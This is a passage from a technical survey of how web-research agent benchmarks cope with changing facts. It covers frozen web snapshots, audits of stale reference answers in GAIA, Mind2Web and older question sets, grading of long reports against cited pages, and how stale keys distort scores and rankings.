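Shen and colleagues attach a date limit to every request in ScholarGym, so papers published later don't count and the list of correct papers doesn't go out of date. Where the original request had no limit, they used the publication date of the newest correct paper. This gives a small hint, because an agent that sees the limit could guess that one of the correct papers came out on that date.

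If its questions are undated, a test on a frozen copy of the web can reward a model for trusting an outdated document, which would be a serious fault elsewhere. *Stale-Document Poisoning* (2026) examines how such a document can override a model's correct, newer answer, using 317 cases from medicine, law, software and platform policies in which the accepted answer has reversed. A model that adopts the old document's answer fails that test, but would be marked correct on an undated question in a frozen test.

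Bosse and colleagues acknowledge that newer models' knowledge "invalidates our snapshot dates", and they expect to periodically make new copies and retest everything. Replacing the copy undermines the main advantage of freezing the web, because scores from the new copy aren't directly comparable with scores from the old one. Researchers can still use an old copy to compare different agent designs built on the same model.

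Old questions can sometimes be reused with a new copy. *Still Fresh?* (2026) compares copies from 2024 and 2025 of code repositories relevant to LangChain, a software toolkit. The newer copy still supported all but one of the key facts needed to answer questions that programmers asked in 2023 and 2024. This doesn't prove that the old answers were still the best advice, and a technical subject may change less than news.

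FutureSearch, the company behind Deep Research Bench, has checked whether newer training data affects results in a related test, where models use frozen pages to forecast events. The questions date from late April and May 2026, and Claude Opus 5 has a May 2026 cutoff. When FutureSearch asked it about five hard-to-guess outcomes from that May, such as who won Eurovision, it got none right. Its usable knowledge seemed to fade around March. Its lead over other models also wasn't concentrated on the questions closest to its cutoff.

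These results suggest that a model with a cutoff slightly later than the copy may not know many of the newer answers. But FutureSearch couldn't rule out that knowing more about the news in spring 2026 helps a model choose better search terms, even if it doesn't know how any of the events turned out.

### What a frozen web leaves out

An agent working from a frozen copy of the web can't find out what is true now, though people use web agents for this. Ning and colleagues list limited coverage of time-sensitive content as a weakness of their system. Chen and colleagues removed 42 questions that relied on Google Maps, because saved map pages can't calculate distances on request.

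Some current information is also hard to store. Bosse and colleagues found that most news sites block the crawler for the team's backup archive. For *Stale-Document Poisoning*, an automated tool captured only 39 of 87 official medical pages because the others were unavailable or blocked it. A frozen collection is therefore likely to have gaps in areas where facts change quickly.

Defenders of frozen collections can answer that a live test doesn't isolate the skill of finding current facts either. An agent's score may fall because the agent got worse at finding them or because the search engine started returning worse pages. The large differences between search tools in BrowseComp-Plus make this a serious concern. A frozen collection is more reliable for deciding which of two models is the better researcher.

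A frozen copy of the web can still test some of the skills needed to answer questions whose answers change. While the copy is newer than a model's training data, the model has to search for recent facts instead of relying on memory. The copy can also include outdated pages. In DR³-Eval, Xie and colleagues used outdated, one-sided and inaccurate pages as distractors, and removing them raised every tested model's score. They didn't test the outdated pages separately, so it isn't clear how much of the improvement came from removing outdated information.

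Results from a frozen copy of the web don't show how well an agent will answer questions about this morning's news. Many of the products people use also can't be tested on a frozen copy. Bosse and colleagues couldn't connect commercial research tools to RetroSearch, so they tested the tools on the live web and left out the quarter of the tasks that required blocking certain pages. Ning and colleagues likewise have no frozen results for the products from OpenAI and Perplexity.

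### Rebuilding old versions of a website

Researchers also can't use a frozen copy of the web to study how agents cope with change. The live web is poorly suited to this too, according to *TimeWarp*, because sites change slowly, unpredictably and outside researchers' control. If an agent fails on a redesigned shopping site, the cause may be the new layout, or the product may no longer be listed.

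*TimeWarp* provides three working websites, an encyclopedia, a news site and a shop, each in six versions modelled on different periods of web design. Some older pages have a search box at the bottom, and newer ones may show pop-up advertisements. An agent attempts the same 231 goals with the same articles and products on every version, so a difference in its score between versions should come from the design.

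Agents that worked from screenshots handled these changes less well than agents that read the page's text, but text-based agents also became fragile after training on only one version. Training on examples from several versions with a modified method raised the score of one small model, Qwen-3 4B, from 20.4% to 37.7%.

The facts are the same in every version, so these results don't show how agents handle outdated answers. Researchers could adapt the method by keeping the design fixed and changing a fact in an article, such as a mayor's name. They would then know exactly when the correct answer changed and could check whether an agent gave the new one.

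## Checking long research reports against live pages

Most of the questions discussed so far have one short answer, which is either current or out of date. People also ask agents for long reports, such as a market overview or a comparison of music streaming services, and one report can make dozens of claims. Because many different reports could be good, benchmark builders usually grade them against a list of criteria, check whether the cited pages support the claims, or do both. Part of such a task can go out of date while the rest remains valid.

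### When two criteria out of five have expired

*LiveResearchBench* (Wang, Ming and colleagues, 2025) presents 100 research tasks, each with a checklist. One asks for a report on the US electric vehicle market. Suppose someone wrote a simpler version in mid-2025, asking about the market "this year", and agents attempt it in December 2026.

| Criterion written in mid-2025 | Still sound in December 2026? |
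|---|---|
| Gives sales figures for 2025 | No, "this year" is now 2026 |
| Lists the federal tax credit for buyers among current incentives | No, the credit ended for cars bought after 30 September 2025 |
| Discusses the supply of public chargers | Yes |
| Compares the prices of at least three manufacturers | Yes |
| Cites a source for every figure | Yes |

An agent that gives figures for 2026 and explains that the tax credit has ended meets three criteria and scores 60%. Another that relies on articles from mid-2025 meets all five and scores 100%. Deleting the two expired criteria would give both agents full marks, so the scores would not show which report was out of date. To rank them correctly, someone has to find out what has changed and rewrite the criteria.

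The marks lost also depend on how a benchmark combines its criteria. LiveResearchBench averages them, so the up-to-date report would lose a fifth of the marks for each expired criterion. *Mind2Web 2* treats some criteria as critical, and failing one reduces the score for that branch of the task to zero. If the tax credit criterion were critical for the entire task, the up-to-date report would score zero.

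The real checklist for the electric vehicle task is more durable. Wang and colleagues list its eight criteria on the project's website. Seven contain no date, and the eighth has a placeholder for the current year. One asks whether the report identifies drivers of growth "such as policy incentives", without naming an incentive. Criteria like this stay usable because they contain no answers, but that also means they can't be used to check whether an answer is correct. A report with badly wrong sales figures for the right year could pass. A separate check for factual consistency wouldn't catch the error, because it looks only for contradictions within the report.

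Some benchmarks also store whole reports for comparison. *FS-Researcher* (2026) describes how DeepResearch Bench, which is unrelated to FutureSearch's similarly named set, compares each new report with one written by Gemini 2.5 Pro's research agent. The *LongCat-DeepResearch Technical Report* (2026) describes a test in which GPT-5.5 acted as judge but the reference reports and criteria stayed the same. Using a newer judge doesn't update the reference reports, so if a law has changed since one was written, the judge may mistake a new report's account of the change for an error.

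### Checking claims against the cited pages

Huang and colleagues set the requirements for the 77 tasks in EverydayBench in advance, but did not fix the answers. One task asks for one to three studio flats to rent, and two agents can recommend different flats and both pass. A program recalculates the monthly and move-in costs and checks them against the user's limits. A language model opens the listing that the agent cited for each flat and checks the rent and availability. A judge then scores each part of the work from one to five, taking these findings into account.

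With this design, the benchmark's maintainers don't have to keep a list of rents up to date, because the landlords do it. The check also fits what the user needs, since even a carefully researched recommendation is of little use if somebody else has taken the flat or the rent has gone up.

Checking the cited page can also expose an agent's outdated knowledge. In a task to find the next meetings of eight machine learning conferences, GPT-5.6 Luna wrote that CVPR 2027 would be in Nashville and that the organisers hadn't published the dates. The page it cited listed the meeting in Seattle from 20 to 25 June. Nashville had hosted an earlier meeting.

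The judge caught 90.7% of the 472 errors that Huang and colleagues planted in agents' work, such as changed prices and citations to the wrong page. It also wrongly downgraded 14 of 120 claims that they had left unchanged.

### The same work, marked 30 days later

When Huang and colleagues scored the same saved work again, the mean score fell from 68.98% to 63.01% after 20 days and to 61.42% after 30.

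The web pages are the most likely cause of this fall. The agents can't have caused it, because their work stayed the same. Random variation in the judge's scoring probably didn't cause much of it, because when the judge marked one full run five times, the scores ranged only from 85.52% to 86.26%.

However, unreachable pages can also lower the score, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of changes in facts. The five repeated markings used the same saved evidence, so they don't show how much scores vary when pages fail to load.

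The score fell by about 0.3 points a day over the first 20 days and half as fast over the next ten. This would make sense if prices and availability changed first and more stable facts later, but three measurements aren't enough to establish a pattern.

In a separate experiment, Huang and colleagues tested whether agents keep their ranking over time. They ran three agents twice, 30 days apart, and scored each run promptly. The scores showed no general decline, and the ranking by average score stayed the same. On individual tasks, 299 of 342 comparisons between agents (87.4%) had the same result both times.

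This suggests that researchers can compare agents tested in different months if they mark each run promptly. If they marked one agent immediately and another a month later, the second would start about 7.5 points behind on these figures. By comparison, giving GPT-5.6 Sol a browser it could operate, instead of search alone, raised its average score on 25 tasks by one point, from 77.4 to 78.4. The gaps between the three tested agents were large compared with the changes from run to run, so the ranking may be less stable for agents with closer scores.

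### Checklists, marking programs and stored claims

Some benchmarks for long research tasks still store answers, including LiveDRBench, despite its name. *Characterizing Deep Research* (Java, Khandelwal and colleagues, 2025) introduces this benchmark, whose 100 tasks cover scientific papers and datasets, flight incidents, and lists of things such as films and books.

| Benchmark | What it stores | How it handles changing facts | Updates |
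|---|---|---|---|
| LiveResearchBench | Checklists | Can insert the current date into questions and checklists | Dates can update automatically, but other criteria stay fixed |
| Mind2Web 2 | A marking program for each task | Checks claims against the pages the agent cites | Promise to repair or replace tasks |
| LiveDRBench | Correct claims | Compares replies with the stored claims | A method for writing new questions, but no fixed schedule |

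The automatic dates in LiveResearchBench are optional. According to its dataset page, which offers 80 of the questions, the default version has dates such as 2025 already filled in. Anyone who uses that version in December 2026 will still be asking agents about the electric vehicle market in 2025. Agents can still answer that question, but it no longer tests whether they can find the 2026 figures.

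The optional setting keeps the question current but can make it unfair in January. On 2 January 2027, the checklist would require market data for 2027. The judge's instructions give no credit for saying that data is unavailable, so an honest agent would lose the point, while one that presented a forecast as data might gain it. The setting also can't replace a carmaker named in the question if it stops making electric cars.

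Wang and colleagues also checked citations for three leading systems on two kinds of task. Their judge opens each link, checks that the page is relevant and then looks for support for the claims. GPT-5's market reports averaged 11.1 invalid links, 10.1 irrelevant ones and 43.8 unsupported claims. Unlike EverydayBench, this check counts an inaccessible page as an error. Marking the reports later would probably increase the number of invalid links, even if the agent had cited pages that worked at the time.

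In *Mind2Web 2*, 57 of the 130 tasks explicitly depend on time, such as those that ask about prices. Most agents did worse on these tasks than on the others. The exceptions included OpenAI's Operator, which works through a live browser, and the human participants also did well on them. Each task has a program that splits the marking into an average of 50 small checks and compares the agent's claims with screenshots of the cited pages. Human reviewers checked 720 of these verdicts and found only seven errors, four of which occurred because the relevant text was in a collapsed section of the page.

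*Mind2Web 2* keeps the marking programs for 120 tasks private and marks submitted answers itself. This makes it harder for developers to train agents on the marking programs, but outsiders can't check whether the criteria have become outdated. A delay between submission and marking could also lower scores, as it did in EverydayBench, unless the cited pages are saved when the answers arrive.

The stored lists in LiveDRBench can go out of date one item at a time. One task asks for animated films that run 80 to 85 minutes and score at least 95% on the review site Rotten Tomatoes. If the stored list has 20 films and a new review lowers one of them to 94%, an agent that correctly returns the other 19 gets full marks for precision (the share of its claims that match the list) but only 95% for recall (the share of the list that it found). The benchmark also has a strict version of these measures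 that uses the lowest item score instead of the average, which would give the agent a recall of zero.

Java and colleagues checked every claim made by the systems they tested and added the correct ones that were missing from the answer key, but this can't keep the key correct as ratings change. To deal with change, they mainly explain how to write new questions from newer papers and events.

They also point out that a task can become too easy even if its answer key stays correct. They wanted questions that no single web page could answer. If a journalist later publishes the full list of short, highly rated animated films, an agent can copy it, and the question no longer tests long research.

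### When the cited page is out of date

A claim can match the page it cites and still be wrong. Suppose an agent names Anne Hidalgo as the current mayor of Paris and cites an article from 2025. A judge that reads only this article will accept the claim for as long as the article stays online. One disagreement in the review of *Mind2Web 2* involved a similar problem. An agent had cited two pages for a year, one giving 2016 and the other 2017. The answer passed because the benchmark requires only one page to support the claim. This rule is a reasonable way to check whether the agent invented the year, but it doesn't show that the year is right.

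A benchmark can reduce the problem by specifying which sources count. In the EverydayBench rental task, the rent has to come from a listing the property controls, so an old advertisement on another site isn't enough. This is harder for a market report, because there may be no official figure for the size of the market.

*CompareDR* (2026) has its judge decide whether the page the agent cited supports the claim, and separately whether all the available evidence does. A citation fails the first test if the cited page doesn't support the claim, even if other sources do. The claim about Hidalgo would pass the first test, but it would fail the second if the evidence included a page about her successor.

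*DeepResearchEval* (2026) describes a fact checker that searches for outside evidence, including for claims without a citation. This search can catch an outdated source, but the checker then has much the same task as the agent. It must find the newest reliable page among many older ones, and its search service may return an old copy.

Live pages may also fail to load. Shen and colleagues cite earlier work in which evaluation failures often came from websites blocking automated visitors or responding too slowly, rather than from agents' mistakes. *CompareDR* therefore tells its judge not to treat a failed page load as a contradiction. The citation checker in *Self-Evolving Deep Research via Joint Generation and Evaluation* (2026) marks claims as "unknown" if it gets only an error message. Counting these claims as errors would penalize agents for citing sites that block software, as many news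 sites do. But if unknown claims aren't penalized, an agent could benefit from citing pages that nobody can open.

Researchers could avoid some of these problems by saving each cited page twice, once when the agent reads it and again when they grade the report. Suppose an agent reports a rent of $1,400 from a listing that has changed to $1,500 by the time of grading a week later. The first copy would show that the agent reported the rent correctly, and the second would show that the figure was now out of date. A benchmark could give separate scores for whether a report matches the pages the agent read and whether it is still correct. Frozen page collections already preserve what the agent read, but they can't show whether the live page has changed since.

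## How many stored answers are out of date and what this does to scores

Finding out how many stored answers have expired requires researching the questions again and comparing the results with the answer key. Several groups have done this for different benchmarks, and their figures range from 12% to 64%. Much of that spread comes from differences in which questions they checked and what they counted as a fault.

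### The audit of GAIA's public questions

In July 2026, anivenu rechecked the 165 GAIA questions whose answers are public and judged 27 of them (16.4%) defective, despite GAIA's rule that answers should not change. They corrected nine reference answers and removed 18 questions they couldn't fix, which left a set of 147 called GAIA-Verified. They didn't rewrite any questions or change the marking program.

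anivenu gives four causes:

- The source changed or disappeared after the annotator used it, or a website retired a feature that the annotator relied on.
- A literal reading of the question leads to a different answer from the one in the key.
- The annotator made a mistake that anyone could have spotted at the time.
- The reference answer breaks GAIA's own formatting rules, which is the problem with two of the questions.

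Only the first of these can make an answer stale, and it doesn't always do so, since a fact can stay true after its source disappears. anivenu writes that staleness and question wording account for most of the defects, but gives no number for each. The 16.4% is therefore an upper limit on the share of stale answers. If staleness caused between a third and a half of the 27 defects, about 5% to 8% of the public answers went out of date in under three years.

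This is one person's published audit, and others may disagree with some of the verdicts. GAIA's validators had accepted these questions in 2023, so in some of the objections to wording, one careful reader is disagreeing with several earlier ones. anivenu made the work easy to check by publishing the evidence for each verdict, naming the exact version of GAIA audited, and keeping each replaced answer next to its correction.

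Some independent support comes from Hugging Face, where users have opened separate threads reporting wrong answers to four public questions, and another reporting wrong answers in "some tasks". These reports don't show whether the answers were wrong from the start or became wrong later.

A year before the audit, researchers looking for this kind of weakness missed it in GAIA. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, wrote a checklist for agent benchmarks and applied it to ten of them. One item requires builders to freeze the test environment when they release the benchmark, and the checklist's explanation advises against relying on websites that keep changing. Zhu and colleagues gave GAIA full marks on this item, reasoning that its setup "is static and does not change over time". Although GAIA's questions are static, agents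 have to search a changing web to answer them.

A defect rate of 16.4% is not unusual. In *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models*, Wang, Bianchi and colleagues (2026) used an AI auditor to inspect 34,285 tasks from 168 benchmarks. It reported major faults in 25.7% of all the tasks and in 17.1% of those that test retrieval. Most of these are probably design faults. The auditor read each task's instructions, answers and tests without running anything, so it would usually miss an answer that was correct when written but has since gone out of date.

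### Tasks on websites that have changed

Two groups have rechecked Mind2Web, a 2023 set of tasks on real websites. Its builders stored copies of the pages and a record of the steps a person took to complete each task. For *WebCanvas* (2024), Pan, Kong and colleagues tried 780 of the tasks on the live websites about a year after the set appeared and found that 96 (12%) had expired because the sites had changed their content or the way they worked. They had already left out tasks that mention particular dates or times, which would probably have expired fastest, so the figure for all of Mind2Web would have been higher.

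Pan and colleagues dropped another 142 tasks because the wording was ambiguous or because they couldn't define the steps that every successful attempt has to include. The other 542 became Mind2Web-Live, and some of these also went out of date. To find them, software replays the recorded steps and reports any that fail, and a person then checks the task. In three months, 18 tasks (3.3%) needed repairs. At that pace, about 13% would need repairs in a year, close to the share of the original tasks that had expired in their first year. Each repair took about half as much human work as the first annotation.

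Xue, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *An Illusion of Progress?*, rechecked 650 randomly chosen Mind2Web tasks about two years after the set's release and found that 47% were invalid or had outdated reference steps. If 12% of the tasks expired each year, only about 23% would have expired by then.

The wider definition probably explains most of the difference. If a shop moves its size filter from the side of the page into a menu, a customer can still find shoes in the right size, but the recorded steps no longer work. Xue and colleagues would count this task among the 47%, while Pan and colleagues would keep it and record the new steps.

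Xue and colleagues then built Online-Mind2Web, a set of 300 tasks. Only 167 come directly from Mind2Web. They rewrote 24 others, took 34 from Mind2Web-Live and wrote 75 new ones. They promise to replace expired tasks with new ones of similar difficulty so that scores from different versions stay comparable.

The 12% and 47% figures do not count stale answers. One *WebCanvas* task is to find top-rated upcoming adventure films on Rotten Tomatoes. The task remains valid when the films change and expires only if the site stops offering such a list. Website tasks therefore show how quickly sources change, but a question set with stored answers could age faster or more slowly.

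A change to a website can also break the marking. OSWorld tests agents that operate a computer, and in some tasks its marking program checks for particular elements in the code of live web pages. Zhu and colleagues found that 13 of the 46 tasks in the Chrome section no longer worked because websites had changed their layouts, addresses or functions. They report that this lowered the section score of UI-TARS, then the best open-source agent on OSWorld, by 28 percentage points. The effect on its overall score would be smaller.

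Thirteen tasks are also 28% of 46, so UI-TARS could lose 28 points only if it would have completed all 13 on working websites and received credit for none. That would be a remarkably good result, so 28 points may be closer to the largest possible loss than to a typical agent's loss.

### Five older sets of factual questions

For questions with short answers, the most detailed study is by Jiang and colleagues, who examined five question sets released between 2017 and 2023. Researchers mainly use these sets to test what models know rather than how well they search, but the answer keys can go out of date in the same way as GAIA's.

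The study had three stages:

1. A language model picked out the time-sensitive questions. According to a human check, it found all of them, with an overall accuracy of 90%.
2. Software searched Wikipedia for the current answer to each question, and GPT-4o-mini extracted it from the results. If Wikipedia didn't cover the subject well enough, the software broke the question into parts and searched the wider web until another model, Qwen2.5-14B, decided that it had enough evidence.
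3. The researchers compared the current answer with the stored one and with the replies of eight language models.

They then calculated the percentage of time-sensitive questions whose stored answer differs from the current one, and the percentage for which a model unfairly lost a point because it gave the current answer instead of the stored one. The table shows the results as of 19 July 2025.

| Question set | Released | Stored answer out of date | Current answer marked wrong (range across eight models) |
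|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 2017 | 37.1% | 9.2% to 19.9% |
| BoolQ | 2019 | 63.8% | 7.6% to 17.1% |
| Natural Questions | 2019 | 24.2% | 9.5% to 24.1% |
| TruthfulQA | 2022 | 36.9% | 8.1% to 23.1% |
| SelfAware | 2023 | 28.3% | 10.5% to 22.5% |

Out-of-date answers make up a much smaller share of the complete sets, because most questions aren't time-sensitive. Pletenev and colleagues' classifier labeled 18% of Natural Questions as having changeable answers. If 24% of those answers are out of date after six years, that is about 4% of the whole set. But a LiveSearch answer key is wrong on about 60% of its questions after one day, so the choice of questions can matter far more than the age of the key.

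The figures in the table may also be too high. Human reviewers approved about 90% of the retrieved answers in a sample of 105. If the other 10% made correct stored answers look out of date, the true figure for Natural Questions would be about 15% instead of 24%. The reviewers checked only whether each answer reflected the evidence the software had found, so they could have approved an outdated answer if the software had found an old page.

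The BoolQ figure of 64% is particularly hard to believe, because the questions have yes-or-no answers and random guesses would disagree with the key only half the time. Jiang and colleagues point to the set's age, but TriviaQA is two years older, Natural Questions appeared in the same year, and both have much lower figures. Errors in finding or matching the answers probably account for a good part of the BoolQ figure.

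The results for GPT-4o-mini have a similar problem. On Natural Questions, it was marked wrong for giving the current answer to 24.06% of the time-sensitive questions, when only 24.19% of the time-sensitive questions had an outdated stored answer. Taken literally, these figures mean that it gave the new answer to more than 99% of the questions whose answers had changed. But GPT-4o-mini also extracted the "current" answers from the search results. If it misinterpreted a question in the same way both times, the researchers would have counted its mistake as an up-to-date answer.

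Jiang and colleagues suggest instead that newer models lose more points because they know more recent facts. That is plausible in general, but four of the other models came out two months after GPT-4o-mini and lost points this way on only 9.5% to 16.0% of the same questions. The study gives good evidence that old answer keys contain many stale answers and that models lose points because of them, but its exact percentages are less reliable.

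### From stale answers to wrong scores

When a stored answer is out of date, an agent misses a point for giving the current answer and gets one for giving the old answer. Any other reply would be wrong even if the key were up to date.

Suppose that a share *s* of the reference answers are stale and that the agent gets a share *a* of the remaining questions right. On the questions with stale answers, it gives the current answer at a rate *q* and the old answer at a rate *m*. Its score would then be:

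- (1 − *s*)*a* + *sq* with a corrected key
- (1 − *s*)*a* + *sm* with the stale key

The first part is the same in both cases, so the stale key changes the score by *s*(*m* − *q*). A negative result means the agent's score is too low. The error is never larger than *s*, but two agents can have errors in opposite directions, so the gap between their scores can be wrong by up to 2*s*.

The next table applies this to two imaginary agents. Agent A searches carefully, while agent B relies mostly on memory. The numbers are invented, except that *s* is set at 0.16 to match GAIA's rate of defects of all kinds.

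| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct on questions with sound answers | 80% | 78% |
| Gives the current answer where the key is stale | 80% | 10% |
| Gives the old answer where the key is stale | 5% | 80% |
| Score with a corrected key | 80% | 67% |
| Score with the stale key | 68% | 78% |

A leads B by 13 points with a corrected key but trails by 10 with the stale one. Far fewer stale answers can reverse the order, because at these rates B overtakes A once about 2.6% of the answers are stale. On GAIA's 165 public questions, five stale answers would be enough.

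The reversal happens because the agents behave so differently when an answer has changed. Another agent, C, might search as A does but find the current answer to 75% of the changed questions instead of 80%. The stale key would lower A's score by 12 points and C's by 11.2, so the gap between them would hardly change. A stale key is therefore less of a problem for comparing agents that all search. Rankings can also stay the same when the web itself changes. Three agents in EverydayBench kept their order over 30 days.

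Annotator mistakes and stale answers affect scores differently. Few agents will independently make the same mistake as an annotator, so *m* is close to zero and every capable agent loses points. A stale answer was once true and still appears on old web pages and in training data, so *m* can be high. It would therefore help to know how many of GAIA's 27 defects are stale answers. Nine annotator mistakes would lower most good agents' scores by a similar amount, whereas nine stale answers could favour agents that don't search.

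Jiang and colleagues measured this error for language models by subtracting the share of a model's replies that matched the stored answers from the share that matched the current ones. Questions whose stored answer is still correct add equally to both shares, so the difference is *s*(*q* − *m*), the same error with its sign reversed. The difference was positive for 70% of the pairings of model and question set, so outdated answers lowered the models' scores more often than they raised them.

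The result changed when the researchers let the models read BoolQ's accompanying passages, which are as old as its answers. For Qwen2.5-7B, the old key lowered the score by 2.7 points without the passages but raised it by 12.2 points with them. The doubts about BoolQ's current answers apply here too, but they affect both figures, so the 15-point shift is more reliable than either figure alone. A search agent that trusts an old article could gain points from an old key in the same way.

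Real cases in which ageing changed a ranking are harder to find. Pan and colleagues compared models on 40 tasks, using both page copies from 2023 and the live websites in 2024. MindAct, a model trained on the 2023 data, got 44.3% of the steps right on the stored pages, and GPT-4 got 28.4%. On the live websites, MindAct completed 25.5% of the necessary steps and GPT-4 completed 41.1%. However, the test on stored pages penalises valid alternatives to the recorded route, while the live test accepts any route that includes the necessary steps. This difference in method could explain much of the reversal.

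### Correcting a score without knowing which answers are wrong

Zhu and colleagues propose a correction for builders who have checked a sample of their reference answers and estimated the share that are wrong. If *e* is that share and *p* is the measured score, they estimate the true score as *e* + (1 − 2*e*)*p*. This treats every verdict on a faulty question as wrong, so a reply marked wrong on such a question counts as right.

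The assumption makes sense for yes-or-no questions but not for most web research questions, because a reply that fails to match a stale answer may also be wrong today. Zhu and colleagues illustrate the method with BIRD, a benchmark in which models write database queries and about 11.65% of the reference answers are wrong. One weak model, T5-Base, has a measured score of 6.3%, which the formula raises to about 16.5%. The model is unlikely to have solved so many of the faulty tasks when it failed almost all the others.

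The correction also depends only on the measured score, so it can't change the order of two agents as long as fewer than half of the stored answers are wrong. Agent B would stay ahead of agent A. To detect a reversal, researchers need to know how often each agent gives the current answer and how often it gives the old one. They can check this on a small scale with GAIA-Verified, which stores both the original and the corrected answer for nine questions.

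Researchers can remove tasks they know are faulty. Wang and colleagues did this for two programming benchmarks, using their AI auditor's findings. Average performance rose by 9.9% on SWE-bench Verified and 9.6% on Terminal-Bench 2, and some models changed rank. Removing faulty questions is safer than adjusting scores by a formula, but if those questions are mostly about changing facts, the remaining ones will be a weaker test of an agent's ability to find current information.

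### Whether 84% is the highest possible GAIA score

If 27 of GAIA's public reference answers are defective, an agent could still score above 84%. Answering every question correctly would match the other 138 answers, which gives 84%, and an agent can also match a defective answer in several ways.

One way is to find an old version of the source. Hu and colleagues reproduce a public question about a 1994 example sentence in the online Collins Spanish-to-English dictionary. It asks for Google's translation of the title of the work that the sentence came from. Collins could replace the sentence, and Google could change its translation. When their system, OWL, worked on this question, its list of sources included a copy of the Collins page that a web archive had saved in November 2016. If Collins had since removed the sentence, that copy might still have contained it.

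A model may also have learned the old answer from its training data, or an agent may find it on a website that has leaked GAIA's answers. If a question is badly worded, an agent may guess what the annotator meant. To match the two answers with formatting faults, it only has to ignore GAIA's instructions and include the article ("a", "an" or "the").

A perfect agent would score roughly 84% if it read every question literally, followed the formatting rules and used only the web as it stood in July 2026. An agent could score higher, but only by giving some answers that are outdated, badly formatted or wrong.

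The defects also make lower scores harder to interpret. OWL's best score of 69.70% means it matched 115 of the 165 answers. If none of those were among the 27 defective ones, it answered 83% of the sound questions correctly. If it matched all 27, it answered only 64% of the sound questions correctly. Both extremes are unlikely, but the range is wide compared with OWL's reported lead of 2.34 points, or about four questions, over OpenAI's Deep Research.

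Hu and colleagues also sorted 52 of OWL's errors by cause. Their categories include poor planning, weak tools and ambiguous questions, but none covers outdated reference answers. If outdated answers caused any of these errors, the researchers must have attributed them to another cause, such as a failure of the web tools. Developers who rely on such a list could spend time fixing an agent that had given the right answer.

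*GAIA Benchmark*, a leaderboard at Princeton University, still ranks agents on all 165 public questions. GAIA's own team has stopped doing so and now accepts results only for the questions whose answers are private. According to the team's *GAIA Leaderboard*, the ranking on the public questions was "no longer informative".

### Why the audit doesn't cover the hidden questions

The highest score on the private leaderboard, from June 2026, is 93.36%, so the system got about 20 of the roughly 300 hidden questions wrong. If 16.4% of the hidden answers were defective too, that would be about 49 answers, and the system would have matched at least 29 of them.

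It may have done so using archives or memory. Copying leaked answers is less likely than on the public questions, although a team that submits many versions of its agent can learn something from the scores. If the team changes one answer and its score rises by a third of a point, it knows that the new answer matches the stored answer.

Alternatively, the hidden questions may have fewer defects. The 165 public questions contain 27 defects, so even if GAIA's builders divided the questions at random, the rate among the hidden ones could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 23%. If they chose the public questions another way, the two rates could be further apart.

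Only GAIA's team can see the hidden answers and find out which explanation is right. The team could recheck the answers and publish only the number that are out of date, which would show how far to trust scores above 90% without revealing any answers.

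## When an agent and the stored answer disagree, which one is out of date

Suppose that in May 2026 an agent names someone as mayor of Paris and a benchmark marks the answer wrong. The score counts this as the agent's error, but the mismatch with the stored answer has at least five possible explanations.

| Cause | How it could happen |
|---|---|
| Old answer key | The key still has Anne Hidalgo, and the agent correctly names her successor |
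| No search | The agent answers "Hidalgo" from memory |
| Old page copy | The agent opens the city's website, but its search service returns a copy from before 28 March |
| Conflicting sources | The agent finds pages naming each of them and trusts the wrong one |
| Judge's old knowledge | The agent and the key both name the successor, but the judge believes Hidalgo is still mayor |

### Finding the cause

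A reviewer can separate these cases with the run log, dated copies of the pages and the history of the source:

1. Compare the reply with the stored answer by hand. If they match, the judge made the mistake.
2. Find out what the correct answer was when the annotator recorded it and when the agent ran. Old versions of a Wikipedia article, a register's record history or dated announcements can show this. If the answer changed in between and the question has no date pin, the key is stale.
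3. If the reply was wrong on the day of the run, read the agent's search queries. If none of them could have revealed the current answer, the agent relied on memory.
4. If the agent did search, read the text it received and compare it with a copy of the page saved at about the same time. If the text matches an earlier version, the agent got an old copy.
5. If the text was current, check whether it contained the right answer. The agent may have ignored it, or other pages may have contradicted it.

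The stored answer and the agent's answer can both be out of date, so finding in step 2 that the stored answer is stale doesn't prove that the agent was right.

Phukan and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4.7 to suggest current heads of Indian state governments who had once been railway minister. It named Mamata Banerjee, who had left office as chief minister of West Bengal on 9 May 2026. The log shows that the model searched for current chief ministers with that background, so it wasn't relying only on memory. One result was an undated West Bengal government page that presented Banerjee as the sitting chief minister. Without a dated copy of that page, a reviewer can't tell from the log whether the government had failed to update it or the search tool had returned an old version.

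This is another reason for researchers to save each page when the agent reads it. It also helps if they download the main source themselves during the run. If they publish this evidence with their verdicts, as anivenu did for GAIA, others can check the conclusions.

Mistakes by the judge are easier to prevent. Phukan and colleagues give their judge the facts that have changed, for example that a person has died, so its verdict doesn't depend on whether those facts were in its training data. One of the researchers checked 800 of the judge's verdicts and agreed with 794. This is little evidence of how well a judge with an old knowledge cutoff would do without being given those facts.

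### Agents that don't check

BlindToChange, released in October 2026, tests whether agents notice a change that the user hasn't mentioned. Phukan and colleagues took 2,078 deaths and 751 ended terms of office from Wikidata, all dated February to June 2026, and had language models write two kinds of question about them.

The computer scientist Tony Hoare, for example, died on 5 March 2026. The direct question asks whether he is alive. The indirect question asks for veteran British computer scientists who could write a foreword to a book about programming languages, and an agent fails it by recommending Hoare.

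An agent could also leave Hoare out by chance. To make this unlikely, Phukan and colleagues first ran each model three times without search and kept an indirect question only if the model recommended the person every time. They then tested eight models on up to 200 pairs of questions about deaths and 200 about terms of office. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for the six models they could test with the developer's own search tool, at a high effort setting.

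| Model | Deaths, direct | Deaths, indirect | Ended terms, direct | Ended terms, indirect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0 | 92.0 | 98.5 | 93.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100.0 | 87.5 | 99.5 | 85.5 |
| Qwen3.7-Max | 100.0 | 72.5 | 99.0 | 83.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 96.5 | 69.0 | 96.0 | 85.7 |
| GLM-5.1 | 98.5 | 64.5 | 91.0 | 74.5 |
| MiMo-V2.5-Pro | 86.0 | 34.5 | 89.6 | 72.2 |

At high effort, nearly all the models got at least 96.5% of the direct questions about deaths right, whichever search tool they used. With the developers' own tools, the median drop from direct to indirect questions was 27.5 points for deaths and 15.0 for terms of office. At low effort, the median drops were 40.5 and 18.7 points. Phukan and colleagues suggest that models check office-holders more readily than deaths because office-holders change routinely.

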